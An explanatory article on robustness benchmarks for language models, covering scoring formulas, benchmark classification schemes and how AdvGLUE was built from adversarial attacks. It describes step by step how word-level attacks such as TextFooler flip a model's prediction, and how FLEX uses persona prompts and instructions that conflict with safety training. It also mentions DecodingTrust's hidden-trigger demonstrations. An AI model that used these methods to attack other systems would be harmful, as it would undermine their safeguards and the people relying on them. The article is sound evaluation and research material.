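# Robustness benchmarks for large language models: adversarial, distributional, consistency and task-specific tests

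## What a robustness benchmark measures

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of whether a large language model still performs well when its input changes or comes from a new source. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An ordinary benchmark has a fixed set of questions, a gold answer for each (the answer that counts as correct) and a scoring rule. A robustness benchmark varies the questions but keeps the same scoring rule. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and classified robustness under risk and reliability, alongside safety, hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and the leaking of private data. Robustness tests fall into four families according to what they target: adversarial, distributional, consistency and task-specific.

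One reason to test robustness is that people do not type the way exam writers do. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a software service that produces altered inputs on demand, points out that real inputs contain typing errors, stray capitals, odd formatting and reworded phrases. A clean item is a test question in its original form, and a model's clean score is the share of clean items it gets right. This score covers only one wording of each question, so two models can both score 80% even if one would get the same questions right in any wording and the other depends on the original wording.

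Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brittlebench* that a single accuracy figure mixes how hard the items are for the model with how much the wording matters, and they use a brittleness score to try to separate the two. An average also hides where the errors fall. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many tasks and measures, notes that accuracy can be high overall and low for a minority group. Clean accuracy is still essential. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, reasonably treat it as a precondition, since a model that fails the clean items has no performance to maintain.

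### A formal definition

Let x be an input, y its gold answer and f(x) the model's output. Kumar and Mishra define robustness as the degree to which f(x) stays stable or correct when x undergoes a perturbation δ, or when the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. A perturbation is a defined change to the input text, such as a typing error or a rewording. A distribution is roughly a kind of text, together with how often each sort of example appears in it. Data from the same distribution as the training or reference data are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution.

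A model can be stable without being correct. Stability requires f(x + δ) = f(x), while correctness requires f(x + δ) = y. A model that answers "Venus" to every wording of a question whose answer is Mercury is stable but always wrong. The consistency rate, the share of answer pairs that agree, measures stability. The scores below all measure correctness.

A single formula can cover both altered inputs and new sources. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, consider a model f trained on pairs (x, y) from a distribution D and tested on pairs (x′, y′) from another distribution D′. Robust accuracy is the expected share of test pairs for which f(x′) = y′. The tester may create D′ by editing items from D, or use existing data from another dialect, another subject area or a newly collected dataset. The formula does not show that a model that copes with edited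 items will also cope with new sources, and Wang and colleagues describe the link between the two as underexplored.

The definition fits some language models and tasks better than others. Researchers can't tell whether test data differ from a model's training data unless they know what it was trained on, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives this as one reason why robustness to new sources is comparatively hard to measure. The condition f(x′) = y′ also requires a way to compare an output with a gold answer. This is easy when the answer is a letter from A to D, but much harder for a summary or an essay, where many texts would be acceptable and, as Wang and colleagues observe, reliable automatic measures of quality are lacking. This partly explains why so many robustness benchmarks use multiple-choice questions.

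### Five steps from source item to score

For most benchmarks, the builders choose source items, alter or replace them, check that the gold answer still holds, run the model, and score its answers.

The source items usually come from an existing benchmark because it already includes gold answers. Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, along with HumanEval (programming tasks) and GSM8K (mathematics problems). The table shows five different changes to an example source item, a question about planets with the instruction "Answer with the letter of the correct option." above it.

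| Change | What the model receives | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean item) | Which of these planets is closest to the Sun? A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars, D. Earth | B |
| Typing error | Which of these plantes is closest to the Sun? Same options | B |
| Synonym | Which of these planets is nearest to the Sun? Same options | B |
| Reworded instruction | "Pick the right option and give only its letter," followed by the clean question and options | B |
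| Reordered options | The clean question, with A. Earth, B. Mars, C. Venus, D. Mercury | D |
| Replacement item from another source | From an astronomy forum: "ok so which one goes round the sun in 88 days?" A. Saturn, B. Jupiter, C. Mercury, D. Neptune | C |

The typing error, the synonym, the reworded instruction and the reordered options are all meaning-preserving perturbations, because the gold answer is still correct and a reader can still derive it from the text. When the options are reordered, the answer is still Mercury but its letter changes, so the answer key must be updated or the scorer will mark correct answers as wrong.

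A benchmark can alter the instruction separately from the question. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents the input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the individual item. One instruction typically serves a whole dataset, so changing P can cause wrong answers on hundreds of unaltered items, while changing x affects only one.

The forum question wasn't made by editing another question, so it has no original version to compare it with. The tester can only compare the model's average score on a set of forum questions with its average on a different set. If the forum questions happen to be harder, the score will fall for a reason that has little to do with robustness.

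An adversarial perturbation is one that a search, or a person, chose because it makes a model fail, so it can't be identified by its appearance alone. The misspelling "Plantes" is adversarial if a program tried dozens of misspellings and kept that one because the model failed on it, but not if it came from a random letter swap. Zhu and colleagues treat finding an adversarial perturbation as an optimisation problem. The search looks for the permitted change to the instruction that maximises the model's loss (a numerical measure of error), summed over the items in the dataset.

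Even random perturbations vary more than their names suggest. A "typo test" might involve one swapped letter or damage to every fifth word. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) varies the word error rate, repeats and duplicates characters, and modifies the answer options of multiple-choice questions. According to *perturber*, researchers tend to write their own perturbation code for each study, and small differences in that code mean the results can't be compared directly. The service it describes offers a common catalogue of 68 perturbations for this reason.

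### Checking that the gold answer still holds

A robustness benchmark can most easily go wrong on validity. A program that swaps words for others that fit the context might change "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" to "Which planet is hottest?", which changes the right answer from Mercury to Venus. If the answer key still lists Mercury, a model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong, while one that overlooks the change is marked right.

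Wang and colleagues cite work which found that a significant portion of the examples from several existing techniques did not preserve the gold answer, or left human raters in strong disagreement about it. One remedy, used in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), is to correct the gold answer by hand where an edit has changed it, and to discard items that no longer make sense or have no proper answer.

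Builders of larger benchmarks check samples. Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as meaning-preserving if it leaves the gold answer unchanged and removes no information that the question needs. They had a language model judge 100 instances for every combination of benchmark and perturbation. Three expert annotators also labelled 35 samples per combination for the riskiest edits: typing errors, merged words, split words and deleted common words. All crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. This is reassuring, but the automatic judge, GPT-4o, also wrote the paraphrases, so the human labels deserve more weight for those.

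Zhu and colleagues showed their altered instructions to human readers, at least 85% of whom found them acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that some instructions had drifted from their intended meaning, but report that their conclusions held after they removed the unacceptable ones. The two percentages are not a basis for ranking the benchmarks, because one measures survival of information and the other measures acceptability to readers.

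Running the model also involves choices. The tester has to hold everything except the perturbation fixed, including the model version, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero and GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning, once per input. They acknowledge that a single run is not enough to separate the effect of the perturbation from variation that would have occurred anyway.

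### When a small edit should change the answer

The right answer is Mercury under every perturbation in the table. Replacing "closest" with "farthest" is as small an edit as the synonym swap, but it changes the gold answer to C, Mars, so a model that still answers Mercury is wrong.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses the term invariance for tests in which the answer should stay the same and equivariance for tests in which it should change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList testing method, has invariance tests and directional expectation tests, which specify how the answer should change. Invariance requires f(x′) = y, and equivariance requires f(x′) = y′, where y′ differs from y.

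A benchmark with only the first sort of test can miss a model's failure to respond to changes in meaning. A model that answers "Mercury" whenever a question contains "planets" and "Sun", regardless of the word between them, would still be correct after the typing error, the synonym and the reordering, so it would get an excellent robustness score. Only the "farthest" version would reveal the problem. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) calls such cases "obstinate" adversarial examples, in which the correct answer changes but the model keeps its old prediction. Wang and colleagues regard the two sorts of test as complementary and want both.

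Tests in which the correct answer changes are harder to build, because somebody has to work out the new answer. A typo generator runs on any text, but no general-purpose program can work out that putting "farthest" in the question changes the answer from Mercury to Mars. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* therefore relied on contrast sets, which are altered versions of existing datasets that the datasets' own authors wrote. These were available for only two of its tasks, one with yes-or-no questions and one with film reviews.

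The phrase "meaning-preserving" is slightly loose, since the criterion concerns the answer. Adding "Venus is the hottest of the four" to the planet question adds meaning to the text, but the edit is allowed because Mercury is still correct and derivable. Wang and colleagues distinguish edits that change a text's meaning from edits that also change its gold answer.

### Accuracy drop, performance drop rate and attack success rate

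The simplest score is the accuracy drop, in percentage points:

accuracy drop = accuracy on clean items − accuracy on perturbed items

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has an accuracy drop of 20 points. The performance drop rate divides that loss by the starting level:

performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy on perturbed items ÷ accuracy on clean items)

For the same model, this gives 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Readers need to know which of the two a figure shows, because usage varies. Kumar and Mishra allow a "drop" to be either absolute or a percentage, so a "20% drop" from 80% could mean a fall to 60% or to 64%.

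Zhu and colleagues introduced the performance drop rate because their tasks used different metrics and their models started from very different baselines. A ratio makes it easier to compare a change in a translation score with a change in classification accuracy than raw differences do. They defined the rate for altered instructions, but it works equally well for altered items, and *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) defines it for a clean and a perturbed dataset. A negative value means that the model did better after the perturbation.

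The drop rate makes weak models look fragile. A fall from 40% to 20% is again 20 points, but the drop rate is now 50%. The measure also ignores guessing. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so a model that falls from 40% to 25% has lost all its above-chance accuracy, yet its drop rate is only 37.5%.

The problem gets worse when the rate is computed for each item and then averaged, because a few improvements can outweigh many losses. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an item whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.8, for a rate of −700%, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 produces a rate of only 87.5%. The rate is undefined if the clean score is zero and the perturbed score is not.

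Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure sought. For wrong answers, the usual count covers only items that the model first got right:

attack success rate = (items right when clean and wrong when perturbed) ÷ (items right when clean)

*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) prints a version of this formula with the division inside the sum, which would mean dividing by zero for every item the model first got wrong. The formula works if it is read as a ratio of two counts.

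The attack success rate can differ from the performance drop rate even on identical data. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 items correctly when they are clean and 60 when they are perturbed. If the perturbation made 20 correct answers wrong and no wrong answers correct, both rates are 20/80, or 25%. If it made 25 correct answers wrong and happened to make 5 wrong ones correct, the drop rate is still 25%, but the attack success rate is 25/80, or about 31%. In safety tests, where the failure is a harmful reply, there is often no prior correct answer to condition on, so the denominator is the number of attempts.

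When an item has several perturbed versions, the tester must also decide how to combine their scores. Average-case scoring takes the mean accuracy over all the versions. Worst-case scoring gives credit for an item only if the model gets every version right. A model that correctly answers nine out of ten versions of the planet question scores 0.9 on it with average-case scoring and 0 with worst-case scoring.

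*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines robustness by the worst case, using a maximum over all permitted perturbations. Benchmarks can only approximate that maximum. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* takes the worst result over a fixed set of mild changes, such as capitalisation and common misspellings, because a true adversarial search would have needed too many queries to each model. A search that covered these changes and others could lower the score but not raise it.

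## The four families and how benchmarks are assigned to them

The division into adversarial, distributional, consistency and task-specific benchmarks comes from Kumar and Mishra, who sort benchmarks by "target dimension", the aspect of robustness each one is supposed to test. The table gives one example from each family.

| Family | Typical perturbation | Example benchmark | Quantity scored |
|---|---|---|---|
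| Adversarial | Changes to characters, words or sentences, produced by methods that look for a model's failures | AdvGLUE, an altered version of the GLUE language-understanding tests | Accuracy on perturbed items; attack success rate |
| Distributional | No edit; the items come from another source, such as questions on news articles instead of Wikipedia | BOSS, which pairs one reference dataset with three from elsewhere for each of five tasks | Out-of-distribution accuracy; gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy |
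| Consistency | Reworded instructions, reordered options, or a new random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) | SCORE | Consistency rate; highest and lowest accuracy |
| Task-specific | A change suited to one task, such as replacing the right option in a logic question with "none of the other options is correct" | ReClor-plus | Accuracy on the altered questions |

Kumar and Mishra also list two groups outside these four. Tests of fairness under stress check whether a model still gives unbiased answers when the prompt pushes it towards a stereotype. The only benchmark in this group is FLEX, which adds hostile instructions and other alterations to questions from existing bias tests. Factuality benchmarks measure whether a model's statements are true, and include TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Most use unaltered inputs, so they test robustness only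 when a tester adds noise or hostile prompts and measures the rise in false statements.

The same survey also divides robustness into seven overlapping dimensions, which don't quite match the four families of benchmarks. One dimension, the handling of noisy input such as misspellings and speech-transcription errors, has no corresponding family. In the survey's table of benchmarks, noise appears only as a second label on R2ATA, a set of reasoning problems with typing errors that a search selected for the damage they do to performance. The table has no heading for how models handle ordinary mistakes.

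### Four different criteria

The four families can overlap in any combination because each is defined by a different property of a benchmark. "Adversarial" describes how the tester chose the perturbation, "distributional" where the data come from, "consistency" how the benchmark is scored, and "task-specific" which task it tests.

A single test can belong to all four families. Suppose a tester takes questions about planets from an astronomy forum, tries fifty misspellings of each, and keeps the one that makes a model fail. The test is adversarial because the misspellings are chosen to cause failure, and distributional because of where the questions come from. It is also a consistency test if the tester records whether the model gives the same answer before and after the misspelling, and task-specific if its purpose is to test astronomy.

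Kumar and Mishra acknowledge a different overlap, in the causes of failure. They point out that a model relying on a misleading cue may fail both on new data that lacks the cue and under an attack that exploits it. Experiments could confirm or refute this, but the definitions would still overlap even if the causes turned out to be unrelated.

The task-specific family also includes CoderEval, a set of programming tasks that researchers have used to look for missing input checks and error handling in model-written code. The benchmark doesn't fit the formal definition of robustness, because "robust" here describes the resulting program. The model's own input never changes, so the test can't show whether the model is stable.

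### R2ATA, ANLI and PromptRobust

Kumar and Mishra discuss R2ATA under adversarial benchmarks and under reasoning. Both placements are correct, because an algorithm searches for the most harmful typing errors and the items are reasoning problems. The double listing causes trouble only if someone counts benchmarks per family, or treats a poor R2ATA result as two independent findings because it appears in two families.

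ANLI is harder to place. It tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote its examples over repeated rounds, working against a model to produce items that were difficult for it, which makes the benchmark adversarial. Yet Kumar and Mishra list it as an out-of-distribution benchmark because BOSS and other studies use it to test models trained on an older inference dataset, MNLI. If a model does well on MNLI and badly on ANLI, the accuracy gap alone doesn't show whether the cause is the unfamiliar source or the deliberately difficult items.

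BOSS has a milder version of this problem throughout. According to Kumar and Mishra, its builders chose out-of-distribution datasets that differed in content from the reference set and on which a baseline model performed significantly worse. By applying the second condition, they selected whole datasets for the failures they cause, much as an adversarial search selects edits. Some of the drop on BOSS therefore results from how the datasets were chosen, at least for models similar to the baseline.

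The survey also describes a related dataset, WANLI, inconsistently. The text, which is more reliable here, describes WANLI as inference examples synthesised with GPT-3, but the table lists ANLI as WANLI's dataset and describes the examples as adversarially collected.

PromptRobust belongs in the adversarial family because it searches for the edits that do the most harm. Zhu and colleagues designed these edits to imitate plausible user errors, such as typing mistakes and substituted synonyms, but even if each edit is realistic, users don't choose their errors to do the most harm. If one of fifty plausible typing errors in an instruction breaks a model, a successful search will find it, whereas a user who makes one of the fifty at random will hit it 2% of the time. PromptRobust scores therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how much everyday mistakes reduce performance.

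### FLEX as an adversarial benchmark

FLEX has its own heading in the survey, but it is constructed as an adversarial test. *FLEX* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes questions from three existing tests of social bias (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet) and recasts them as multiple-choice questions. Two options express a stereotype, such as "The Malian one" and "The Brazilian one", and the gold answer is always "Not enough information". The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-3.5 answered neutrally in their clean form.

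The benchmark then alters its prompts in three ways. Persona injection tells the model to play a character related to the question, such as a "kid" or an "elder" for a question about age. Competing objectives add an instruction that conflicts with the model's safety training, such as one discouraging refusals. Text attacks introduce typos, swap words or rewrite the question, and one type of rewrite explicitly asks the model to choose between the two biased options.

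Jung and colleagues ran each candidate alteration five times on GPT-3.5 and discarded it if the model gave the fair answer three or more times. When several alterations remained for one question, they picked one at random while keeping the three kinds balanced. This left 3,145 items. GPT-3.5 is the surrogate model, the one they used to find failures, so results for every other model measure how well those failures transfer.

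Transfer varied a great deal between models. Averaged over the three kinds of alteration, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 78.4%, while that of Llama3-8b, a small open model, fell from 66.6% to 36.5%. Llama3-8b did worst under competing objectives, where its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 19.5%. Competing objectives barely affected GPT-4o, which lost the most accuracy under text attacks, falling from 79.3% to 65.4%.

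That last result matters for the classification because text attacks mostly contain no hostile instruction or persona. A model can therefore lose marks on FLEX because it resists pressure badly or because it handles altered wording badly, and the average combines the two. The average also comes from alterations that had already defeated GPT-3.5, so it doesn't estimate how often a typical hostile prompt produces a biased answer. A reader who classifies FLEX under fairness alone could easily miss both limitations.

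### OODRobustBench and image classifiers

Kumar and Mishra's survey lists OODRobustBench among the out-of-distribution benchmarks and describes it without mentioning images, but the benchmark doesn't test language models. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 or ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures.

Their design combines two of the four families. They ran adversarial attacks on pictures from unfamiliar sources and on pictures degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather or digital processing. They also tried types of attack that were not used in training. In the three main settings, accuracy under attack averaged 18, 31 and 24 points lower in these new conditions than in the familiar ones.

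The rankings also changed. On CIFAR10, one training method ranked 70th for robustness under familiar conditions but 3rd under new ones, while another fell from 22nd to 57th. Even so, Li and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness had a linear relation under many of the shifts, strong enough to predict one from the other.

It would be a mistake to apply that relation to language models. In one setting, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, but replacing "closest" with "nearest" has no comparable numerical size, and even a one-word edit can change the right answer. Kumar and Mishra also report that, for language models tested on BOSS, the relation between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data was sometimes linear and sometimes piecewise or V-shaped. OODRobustBench is best left out of counts of language benchmarks, although its practice of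 attacking models on unfamiliar data would be worth copying.

Recording all four properties for each benchmark avoids most of these disputes:

| Benchmark | Choice of perturbation | Source of items | Score | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2ATA | Search for harmful typing errors | Existing problem sets | Loss of accuracy | Reasoning |
| ANLI | People working against a model | New examples | Accuracy | Natural language inference |
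| PromptRobust | Search for harmful edits to instructions | Existing datasets | Performance drop rate | Several |
| SCORE | Fixed in advance | Existing benchmarks | Consistency rate; range of accuracy | Several |
| FLEX | Trials on GPT-3.5 | Existing bias tests | Accuracy; attack success rate | Choosing a neutral answer |
| OODRobustBench | Search for harmful pixel changes | Familiar and unfamiliar images | Accuracy under attack | Image classification |

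### Other classifications

Zhang and colleagues divide the field into adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness and evaluation. All benchmarks fall under evaluation, where they are grouped as adversarial, out-of-distribution, domain-related or bias benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues use "adversarial" much more broadly than Kumar and Mishra do, to include accidental spelling mistakes and very long inputs. BAMBOO, a collection of long-document tasks, therefore counts as an adversarial benchmark, although nobody chose its documents to make a model fail.

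The two surveys also classify other benchmarks differently. Zhang and colleagues put several reasoning tests under out-of-distribution robustness, whereas Kumar and Mishra treat reasoning as task-specific. One survey groups UMWP, a set of mathematics problems that have no answer, with scientific questions, and the other groups it with hallucination. Consistency has no heading in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, although their formal definition of robustness includes a term for it. PromptRobust appears under that name in their table of datasets and as PromptBench in their table of benchmarks, so a careless reader could count it twice. Their scheme usefully places methods for improving robustness alongside the weaknesses they address, but its "adversarial" label no longer indicates that someone deliberately looked for failures.

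*TRUSTLLM*, a broad assessment by Sun, Huang and colleagues of how far language models can be trusted, separates accident from malice more sharply. It places malicious attacks, such as prompts designed to get round safety training, under safety. Robustness then covers out-of-distribution inputs and natural noise, which the paper defines as unintentional errors by ordinary writers. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) similarly focuses on natural-language perturbations. This separation helps developers because unintentional errors and deliberate attacks call for different defences.

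Sun and colleagues measure natural noise partly with AdvGLUE, although its items come from adversarial attacks. Their other noise test, AdvInstruction, alters open-ended requests, such as one for a travel plan, in eleven ways and compares the replies before and after. These requests have no gold answer, so this would be a consistency test under Kumar and Mishra's scheme. Average similarity between the replies ranged from 88.8% for Vicuna-7b to 97.6% for Llama2-70b. But Sun and colleagues ran generation tasks at temperature 1, so two replies would differ even if the request were unaltered. Similarity also doesn't measure quality, since two similar replies can both be bad.

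*DECODINGTRUST* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which assesses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, devotes three of its eight headings to robustness: adversarial, out-of-distribution, and adversarial demonstrations. The separate heading for demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt, is useful because a misleading example can cause errors even when the question itself is unaltered, and the other schemes have no obvious place for such cases. Examples with a hidden trigger misled both models, and GPT-4 was more vulnerable.

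Their out-of-distribution heading is less tidy. The training data of GPT models is secret, so they couldn't assume any existing dataset was new to the models. They therefore made unfamiliar text by editing film reviews into the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or romantic poetry. They also included misspellings and extra spaces from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which uses them to test invariance. Zhang and colleagues would call the misspellings adversarial, so the three schemes classify the same misspelling differently.

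The same heading covers questions about events after the models' training, which Wang and colleagues want the model to decline to answer. On questions from 2023, GPT-4 declined 72.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 35.7%. GPT-4's accuracy was correspondingly lower, at 20.2% against 44.5%. GPT-4 does worse on accuracy but better on refusal, so "out-of-distribution robustness" means little here unless the reader knows which one the tester wanted.

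These differences in labelling can have a large effect on the reported numbers. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM both tested GPT-4 on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. In DecodingTrust, ordinary misspellings and extra spaces lowered its accuracy from 94.4% to 93.8%. In TrustLLM, which used the AdvGLUE version of the task and labelled it "natural noise", accuracy fell from 95.3% to 76.6%. The comparison is rough because the items differ and AdvGLUE also includes sentence-level changes and human-written attacks. Still, the 19-point loss is a poor estimate of the effect of accidental errors, since a direct test of such errors found a loss of less than one point.

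*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* separates edits that should leave the answer unchanged from edits that should change it. This distinction avoids this confusion because it depends only on the gold answer, and with it the user knows exactly what a correct response would be. However, it doesn't cover a forum question with no clean counterpart, and it doesn't show whether anyone searched for the edit. The shared catalogue in *perturber*, which sorts perturbations into 11 families by type of edit, has the same two gaps.

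Giving each benchmark a single main label affects which kinds of test appear to be missing, whichever scheme a survey uses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies safety tests for agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. Robustness was the only risk category with no primary benchmark, although AgentDojo measures how much an agent's usefulness falls under attack and a few other benchmarks report variation between runs. The labels explain only part of this gap, because none of the benchmarks systematically tested whether an agent behaves the same way when only the wording of a request changes.

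## Adversarially altered test examples

An adversarial test set usually begins with an attack, a program that edits a test item until a model gets it wrong. Most attacks change individual words. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting altered text, still tests only against word-level attacks, because spell-checkers often catch misspellings, and rewrites of whole sentences succeed less often and stray further from the original meaning.

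### How a word-level attack works

Suppose a model correctly labels the film review "The plot is foolish and slow" as negative, with 97% confidence. The attack first ranks the words by importance, often by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If confidence falls to 70% without "foolish" and to 82% without "slow", but barely changes without "plot", the attack starts with "foolish".

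The attack then tries a list of substitutes. "Silly" leaves the model's confidence in the negative label at 90%, "daft" at 84% and "unwise" at 61%, so the attack keeps "unwise" and moves on to "slow". Replacing "slow" with "gradual" takes confidence below 50%, so the prediction flips to positive and the attack stops. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the prediction flips.

This search is greedy, settling each word before considering the next. It can miss two edits that do harm only in combination, but it takes little computation. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TextFooler attack and reports that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text.

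The result, "The plot is unwise and gradual", also shows how substituting synonyms can go wrong. A thesaurus would list both substitutes, but hardly anyone would write the sentence, and some readers would no longer be sure it is a complaint.

The main word-level attacks differ mostly in their source of substitute words. The examples in the table come from AdvGLUE, the benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*.

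| Attack | Source of substitutes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Misspellings: an added space, a missing letter, a neighbouring key, a lookalike character or two swapped letters | "huge" → "hu ge" |
| TextFooler | Words with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how a word is used) | "chest" → "torso" |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words that the language model BERT predicts for that position | "less" → "smaller", in "far less funny" |
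| SememePSO | Words that share basic units of meaning in HowNet, a knowledge base | "influenced" → "infected" |

*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses BERT to suggest substitutes for a word while leaving the original word visible. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so it could also suggest substitutes with the original hidden, but if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the word visible produces substitutes closer in meaning and needs only one run of BERT. BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so a dictionary filters out the antonyms.

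SememePSO replaces the greedy search with particle swarm optimisation. It keeps a population of altered sentences (60 in AdvGLUE) and repeatedly shifts them towards the most damaging combinations found so far.

Wang, Xu and colleagues added a fifth attack, CompAttack, which mixes misspellings with the other kinds of substitute. It needs access to the model's internal workings and minimises

size of the edit + c × attack objective

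where the attack objective measures how far the model is from the desired mistake, and c sets how much that matters relative to keeping the edit small.

### Attacks on whole sentences, and items written by people

Syntactic attacks change a sentence's structure. SCPN, a paraphrasing model, rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical template. AdvFever applies 23 fixed rules that should preserve meaning, though the results can be clumsy. One rule turns "the video game is a lot more fun" into a sentence that begins "There exists a lot more fun". T3 converts a sentence into a numerical representation of its grammatical tree, adjusts the numbers for up to 100 steps, and converts the result back into words.

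Distraction attacks add irrelevant text without changing the original words. StressTest appends phrases such as "and true is true", and CheckList appends random web addresses or user names. Neither needs to search for effective additions, because people chose these in advance to exploit suspected weaknesses.

People can also write the entire test example. AdvSQuAD pairs the question "What day was the Super Bowl played on?" with a sentence giving the date of the "Champ Bowl". The sentence shares words with the question but doesn't answer it.

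ANLI is the most elaborate of the human-written test sets. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes three rounds of writing, in which the writers also explained their examples. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the enlarged dataset, set aside a new test set, and had people try to beat the new model. In one item, a Slovakian fashion model has twice appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the system must decide whether it follows that she lives in Italy. The text neither supports this nor rules it out, but the models that Wang, Xu and colleagues tested labelled it a contradiction.

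To find out why models fail on such items, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hand-labelled ANLI's development sets with the kinds of inference each item requires. Researchers can use these labels to see which kinds a model most often gets wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

### Building AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE combines 14 attack methods: five at word level, five at sentence level and four that supply human-written items. It covers five GLUE tasks. Two are SST-2 (film reviews) and MNLI (natural language inference), and the others are:

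- QQP: do two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing?
- RTE: does one text follow from another or not?
- QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question?

Wang, Xu and colleagues took clean items from GLUE's public development sets and ran the attacks against three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the altered items in four stages.

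1. **Transfer.** An example made against one surrogate had to fool the other two as well.
2. **Size of the edit.** They rejected word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the examples that an automatic measure, BERTScore, rated closest in meaning to the originals.
3. **Agreement.** Five crowd workers labelled each example, and at least four had to agree.
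4. **Gold answer.** The label the workers agreed on had to match the original one.

The 15% limit is strict for short texts. "The plot is foolish and slow" has six words, so changing one alters 17% of it. Workers had to label at least 17 of 20 practice items correctly to qualify. Out of 100 candidates for each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 and 33 for MNLI.

Distraction items and human-written items did not go through these filters because they were considered valid by design or had already been checked by people. The final test set has 4,978 items, of which about half come from word-level attacks, a third from sentence-level attacks and 15% from human writing.

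### What the filters removed

To measure how many successful attacks survive, Wang, Xu and colleagues defined a curated attack success rate:

curated attack success rate = (successful examples that pass every filter) ÷ (items right when clean)

The filter rate is the share of successful examples that the filters reject, or one minus the curated rate divided by the raw rate.

The average success rate of eight automatic attacks on SST-2 fell from 63.5% to 6.5%. The table breaks down the losses for the five word-level attacks. The four middle columns give percentages of the successful examples.

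| Attack on SST-2 | Raw success rate | Failed transfer | Too many words changed | No agreement | Changed label | Curated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 89.1 | 58.9 | 14.7 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| TextFooler | 95.4 | 63.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| TextBugger | 88.1 | 64.9 | 22.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| CompAttack | 31.9 | 53.6 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 39.8 | 66.9 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
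| Average | 68.8 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 6.8 |

Across the five tasks, the filters rejected roughly 90% of successful examples. On SST-2, 61.5% of the word-level examples were rejected because they didn't fool the other surrogates, though such examples can still be valid. Human judgement removed only 12%. On MNLI, 41% failed to transfer, 39% changed too many words, and human judgement removed about 14%. These figures don't support the paper's abstract, which attributes the rejections to examples that changed the meaning or also misled the human annotators.

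That 12% is still worrying, because most examples never reached a human. Only about 22% of the SST-2 examples survived the two automatic stages, and the annotators rejected more than half of those. That rejection rate can't be applied to all the generated examples, because the transfer filter may well let through a disproportionate number of invalid ones. If an edit really turns a complaint into praise, every competent model will change its answer.

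The attacks also differ in how well people can read the altered text. Annotators rejected about 3% of TextBugger's examples on SST-2 and 17% of SememePSO's. People can usually recover "huge" from "hu ge", but replacing "influenced" with "infected" changes the meaning.

Annotators still disagree about some labels after filtering. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared one randomly chosen annotator with the majority on the remaining SST-2 examples, and the two agreed 87% of the time. A model that scores in the high eighties may therefore be about as reliable as a single human annotator.

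### Scores from before chatbots

The original AdvGLUE results are for models that predate chatbots. Researchers trained each model on GLUE's training data to output one of a fixed set of labels rather than a written reply.

| Model | Average on GLUE | Average on AdvGLUE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa (Large) | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
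| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

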